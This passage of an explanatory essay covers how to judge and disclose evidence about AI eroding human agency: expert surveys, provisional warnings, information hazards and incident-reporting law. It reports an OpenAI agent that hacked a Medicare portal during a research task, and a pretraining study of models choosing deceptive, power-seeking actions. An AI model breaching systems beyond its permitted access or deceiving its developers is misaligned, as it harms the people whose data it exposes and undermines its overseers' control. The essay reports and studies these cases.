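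Panel members rated only the risks they said they knew about from Slattery and colleagues' list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or authoritarian rule that the world could not escape. In a separate question, everyone picked the three risks that worried them most.

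| Risk | Rank by severity | Rank by share who picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 4th | 2nd (23.5%) |
| False information | 5th | Outside the top five |
| Loss of a shared picture of reality | Outside the top five | Joint 4th (21.6%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | 8th |
| Loss of human agency | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| Devaluation of human effort | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |

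Three of the 24 risks tied for the highest severity: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. The panel estimated an 18% chance that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm within five years if there were no new safeguards. It estimated at least a 5% chance for every risk, including loss of agency, even with safeguards.

The low rank of overreliance is weak evidence that it is minor. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. None of the ten was a loss of judgment, cultural variety or friendship, so a panel member who feared those had to rate them as some other kind of harm. Five years is also a short time for a loss that may take a generation. Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance may have ranked higher as a worry because the scale missed some of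 people's concerns. They also acknowledge that sudden harms may be easier to picture on the scale than gradual social change.

The high probabilities deserve caution too. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the panel members rated the risks they had chosen to study. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, which is a serious weakness in a study of harms to culture.

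Even agreement within the panel isn't fully independent, because members could read one another's comments and AI-written summaries between rounds. If a summary made one argument sound stronger than it was, it could have moved many members in the same direction.

Such a survey shows that informed people still hold a view after reading the reasons against it, which helps a funder decide what to study first. It can also show what kind of disagreement remains. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle most disputes about who is vulnerable to a risk, but that disputes about who is responsible are largely about values. The survey can't establish that a harm is occurring or how often it occurs. The team tested for consensus only on vulnerability and responsibility. The experts differed sharply on severity, specifically about how likely catastrophe was.

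Experts can also be wrong when they agree. For decades many childcare authorities advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain.

### Review by critics and by the people affected

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but they say the bank did not influence the analysis. Many panel members also co-wrote the paper, and nine worked for leading AI companies. The team disclosed all this and published its data, so others can check the work. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, so a reviewer should ask which result the funder or the researchers would have disliked, and whether the study could have produced it.

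A statistician with no stake in the result should repeat the tenant study's calculations. A sceptic who expects no erosion should review the plan before the trial starts, while it can still be fixed. The company that makes the chatbot should be able to correct factual errors but not delay or block publication.

Tenants should also review it, and be paid for their time. They may know of a rival explanation that researchers have missed, for example that landlords now use chatbots too and their letters have become harder to judge. They may also object that the study ignores what they value most. Someone who used to pay every rent increase out of fear, and now writes back, may not care about losing 6 points on a test.

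Review by critics often fails to produce agreement. In one project by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics and people worried about AI spent weeks examining one another's arguments. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Such exercises are still useful because they show which disagreements could soon be settled by evidence. An analyst should publish the objections that remain, since readers who see only the points of agreement will overestimate how much is settled.

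### Drafting the claim

Applied to the evidence available in late 2026, these steps don't support the claim that AI advice is eroding judgment. The clearest harm was to pupils learning mathematics, and the experiments on adults were either very short or gave conflicting results. *Who's in Charge?* looked at single conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone's judgment declined over time.

An honest draft would make a narrower claim: "Pupils who can get answers from a chatbot may do worse without it than pupils who never had one. Nobody yet knows whether adults lose judgment they already have." This version includes who is affected, the comparison group and the main gap in the evidence. It is also more useful than the original because it points to a remedy, which is to give pupils chatbots with safeguards for learning. Whom to tell, and in how much detail, is a separate decision.

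### When to warn before the analysis is finished

The tenant study would take at least two years, including recruitment and review, and by then people would be using different chatbots. Even the expert survey came out seven months after its last round. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The harm may arrive before governments are ready if they wait for strong evidence, but measures they take early on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

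There are strong reasons not to finish every step of the analysis before announcing the risk. Some losses can't be undone, and some baselines disappear while researchers are still planning. Demanding complete proof also helps anyone who profits from delay. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969, long after scientists had linked smoking to cancer.

But early action can go wrong. In 1976 the American government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. A false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

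The response to chlorofluorocarbons, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, went better. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The early evidence was incomplete, but spray cans had cheap substitutes, so a mistaken ban would have cost little. Costlier limits on other uses came later, when the evidence was stronger.

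This suggests a rule for provisional warnings. An analyst should issue one before finishing the analysis if three conditions hold:

1. At least one study with a fair comparison has found the harm, or there is separate evidence for most links in the causal path.
2. Waiting would allow harm that people could not easily undo.
3. The action the warning recommends is cheap and reversible, and would do little damage if the warning proved wrong.

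The analyst should state in the warning what is still unknown and what result would lead them to withdraw it. The warning should also have an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody reviews the evidence and renews it.

Under this rule, schools should be advised now to have pupils attempt a problem before asking a chatbot. A trial has found harm, pupils get few second chances at school mathematics, and the advice costs almost nothing. A ban on chatbots in schools would fail the third condition because it would also take away the tutoring that helps. A warning that adults are losing their judgment would fail the first condition, and it would be better to fund the tenant study.

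The rule is hardest to apply to gradual disempowerment. No trial can test it, and there is good evidence for only some of the steps that would lead to it, such as competition pushing companies to automate. A general alarm would therefore be premature. But keeping records of which public decisions AI makes can be justified without a warning, and would supply some of the missing evidence.

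## What to make public, to whom and when

Publishing a true finding can do harm. Suppose a research team has two results. The first is a sequence of chatbot messages that wins undecided voters over to whichever candidate its user names. The second is that residents' objections in forty towns have stopped changing planning decisions since officials began to rely on AI. Both results concern human agency, but publishing the first would help anyone who wants to steer an election, while publishing the second would mostly help residents.

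### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. The definition excludes false alarms, which do harm in more familiar ways.

The exact wording of the voter messages would be what the philosopher Bostrom calls a data hazard. Announcing only that such a sequence exists would be an idea hazard, because a well-funded campaign might then work out the messages itself. Pointing out a danger that is already public can create an attention hazard. For example, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018).

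Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a former British spy's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks the best response is often to ignore them, because information does so much good. Someone who wants to withhold a finding therefore needs a stronger reason than that it fits one of his categories.

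### Potency, rarity and who benefits

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies catastrophic risks, suggests asking how potent and how rare a piece of information is. Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. Rarity depends on how many people already know it or would soon discover it anyway.

Information with little potency can be shared freely. Hiding potent information that is already widely known achieves little, so it makes more sense to stop people from using it. For example, it is widely known that nuclear weapons are possible, so governments control access to nuclear materials. Only information that is both potent and rare needs careful thought about whether and how to share it.

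The team's two results get the same answers to these questions, since both could matter to a whole country and nobody else has either, but they differ in who could use them. Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones, and that depends on who the bad actors are. Publishing an easy trick does little harm and helps defenders if the bad actors are a few highly skilled people who would probably discover it themselves, but many unskilled people might never discover it unless somebody published it. A large country's intelligence service may already have something like the voter recipe, but a resentful council candidate with only a chatbot to help does not.

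Lewis and colleagues also consider the missing information that is hardest to discover to be the most hazardous. For example, a paper could freely discuss the well-known fact that flattery works on voters, but leave out the order of messages that took its researchers a year to find.

The planning measurement is useful to a different group, local residents. If enough of them learn that objections have no effect, they can demand changes or vote out the council. Developers could misuse the results by sending bad applications to towns that never overrule the AI. The team could avoid most of this by publishing the overall result first and giving towns a few months to fix their procedures before naming them.

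### Why habits from software security may not fit

AI researchers have taken much of their thinking about publication from computer security, where openness often works well. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, who can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publishing the flaw after that does little harm, and attackers might well have found it anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers can't assume the same of AI.

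Their main reason is that AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that nobody can change with a software update. Advising the public to be more suspicious may also lead people to distrust true information.

Locks pose a similar problem. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said no simple remedy was completely effective, short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

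Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion fits the recipe for swaying undecided voters, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect those voters.

Their analysis mainly covers deliberate misuse and leaves out wider effects such as unemployment, so it can't settle what to do with the planning measurement. But if social weaknesses are hard to repair, that is, if anything, a reason to publish the measurement. No company can restore residents' influence over their council from a distance, and the residents can't start restoring it until enough of them know that something is wrong.

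### Whether findings about lost influence should be open by default

A government that kept such a finding secret would be making another decision without involving the people it affects. Secrecy also tends to benefit the people who keep it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that many insiders get most of their power from access to classified information.

Outsiders also catch mistakes. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins didn't neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse. When other laboratories later examined samples, their results contradicted the original report, including its claim about antitoxins. The secrecy had severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment and made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

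The case against openness starts from what Bostrom calls a norm hazard, which arises because some good habits last only as long as people expect others to keep them. People have reason to be honest in a country where most others are, but true news of widespread corruption can make them stop. If residents learn that objections no longer work, some will stop objecting, and officials will have even less reason to listen. The news could also encourage a government that wants to depend less on its citizens. And people can easily exaggerate a headline about forty towns into a claim that democracy is over.

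Openness still seems the better default, mainly because publication tells residents much more than it tells officials. Officials can already see that objections no longer trouble them, whereas each resident sees only one refusal and may assume their objection was weak. The default shouldn't extend to details that show how to exploit the weakness. Anyone who withholds more than that should have to give a reason and a date for reconsidering.

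### What a warning does to people

A warning could produce fatalism, because someone who believes that a loss of influence is inevitable has no reason to resist it. Research on frightening messages in general is fairly reassuring. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers in 2015 and found that such messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do.

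But many of those messages recommended something a person could do alone, such as getting vaccinated. No single act restores a town's influence over its planners, so a warning about losing that influence would have to include a realistic first step, such as asking the council to publish how often officials overrule the AI.

Telling people that a bad habit is common can also spread it. In an Arizona national park, Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs saying that many past visitors had taken petrified wood. Visitors then stole nearly 8% of the pieces the researchers had marked, compared with under 2% when the signs asked them not to take any. A warning that everyone now lets AI decide could make doing so seem normal too. Adding, where true, that officials in other towns still read every objection might weaken this effect.

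Panic is most likely when people gain by acting before others do. In September 2007, news that the British bank Northern Rock needed emergency support led depositors to queue to withdraw their money, which weakened the bank further. People who are losing influence slowly have no such reason to rush.

A warning about an AI system can also advertise it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because of concerns about misuse. The decision attracted press coverage and probably made the model sound more powerful than a routine release would have. One way to reduce this problem is to describe what happened to people rather than how clever the machine is. For example, a report that officials had approved 98% of an AI's recommendations without opening the file would not help sell the product. There is less support for the fear that warnings distract people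 from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this with their headlines.

### Whether warnings make AI behave worse

Language models learn from text on the internet, including text about AI. If much of that text describes machines that deceive people, a model might learn to do the same, and warnings about AI deception would then help to cause it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models that differed mainly in the amount and kind of text about AI they learned from.

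The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. For 2,671 scenarios, the researchers used AI to write thousands of documents about similar situations. They added these documents to the training text, making up about 1% of the total. They wrote none for the other 1,503 scenarios, to see whether any effect carried over to them.

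| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate by 6 percentage points in scenarios like the ones they described, but not in the others. Removing text about AI lowered both rates, which is better evidence that ordinary text has an effect. But the filter removed neutral discussion and science fiction as well as warnings, so the result doesn't show that the warnings had raised the rates.

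The models then went through the kind of further training companies use to make chatbots helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model with the added bad examples made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But some of the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only late in the initial training. Most of the benefit from the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

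These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered questions with two options rather than acting in the world. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and their safety training was simpler than what the leading companies use. The added documents described AI that deceives people or seeks power, whereas a warning about gradual disempowerment may describe AI that does exactly what its owner asks. The experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from such a warning.

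The results therefore give people little reason to stop publishing warnings. Developers could apparently do more good by training models on more descriptions of AI behaving well. Doing so lowered the models' average scores on ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same information, and any one of them can release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse.

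Suppose ten researchers each have a copy of the voter recipe, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. The group is much less reliable than any of its members because the person least worried about the harm decides for everyone. If all ten reasoned alike and made the same mistakes, the risk would stay near 10%.

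Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If publishing the planning measurement would do good, and each of ten holders has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will block it. If they vote instead, and publish only when at least six agree, the chance of either mistake falls below 0.2%.

A vote works only if the holders know about one another and accept the result, which is unlikely if they work for rival companies. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers make a habit of asking what decision they would want everyone in their field to make, which they can do without meeting.

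### The cost of silence

Delaying disclosure can leave people exposed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test when it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved files that weren't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

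| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

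The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days before it told anyone in Australia, and the agency then took another five days to switch the portal off.

OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This was a small example of the evidence dilemma, but the agency could check the flaw itself, and did so within two days of starting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

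A confidential briefing can give the officials who receive it their own reasons to keep quiet. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public without mutual agreement, and Australians heard nothing until late September, about two weeks after OpenAI's email.

Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of this incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It was also an easy case for disclosure, because the victim was identifiable and somebody could fix the flaw. When a whole population slowly loses influence, there is no equivalent of a security team to notify, so the problem could go undisclosed for much longer.

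### Choosing a form of release

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the evidence and act on it | Nobody can take it back |
| Summary | The public learns the conclusion without the method | Outsiders can't check it |
| Staged release | Defenders get time to prepare | Others may publish first, or defenders may waste the time |
| Confidential briefing | The people best placed to act hear quickly | They may keep it to themselves |

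GPT-2 shows a limit of staged release. OpenAI published larger and larger versions during 2019, but two master's students at Brown University built and released their own before OpenAI had finished. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same.

In November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Readers therefore can't judge whether the evidence supports what the government intends to do.

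The research team could brief election authorities and AI companies on the voter recipe, and tell the public only that such a method exists, how strong it is and how to recognise it. Even that might give a campaign the idea, but voters can hardly guard against a method they have never heard of. The team could share the planning measurement with the towns first and then publish it. It should announce the publication date at the start so that no council can quietly delay it.

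### What the law makes companies disclose

Disclosure laws for AI mostly concern incidents. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice suggests deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect.

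The Medicare breach might not have been reportable under SB 53, which covers most such incidents only if they involve injury or catastrophic risk. Australia may require reports of a wider range of incidents. The review advised the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of both AI misbehaviour and cyberattacks. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, but the legislation isn't due until 2027.

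None of these reporting rules would reveal the planning measurement, because there was no single event for a company to report. Europe's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires very large platforms to publish reports on their systemic risks, though they may remove confidential information. But the act doesn't require a council or its AI supplier to tell residents how often their objections change a decision. Residents could ask under freedom-of-information laws, but they would get an answer only if somebody had kept the figures.
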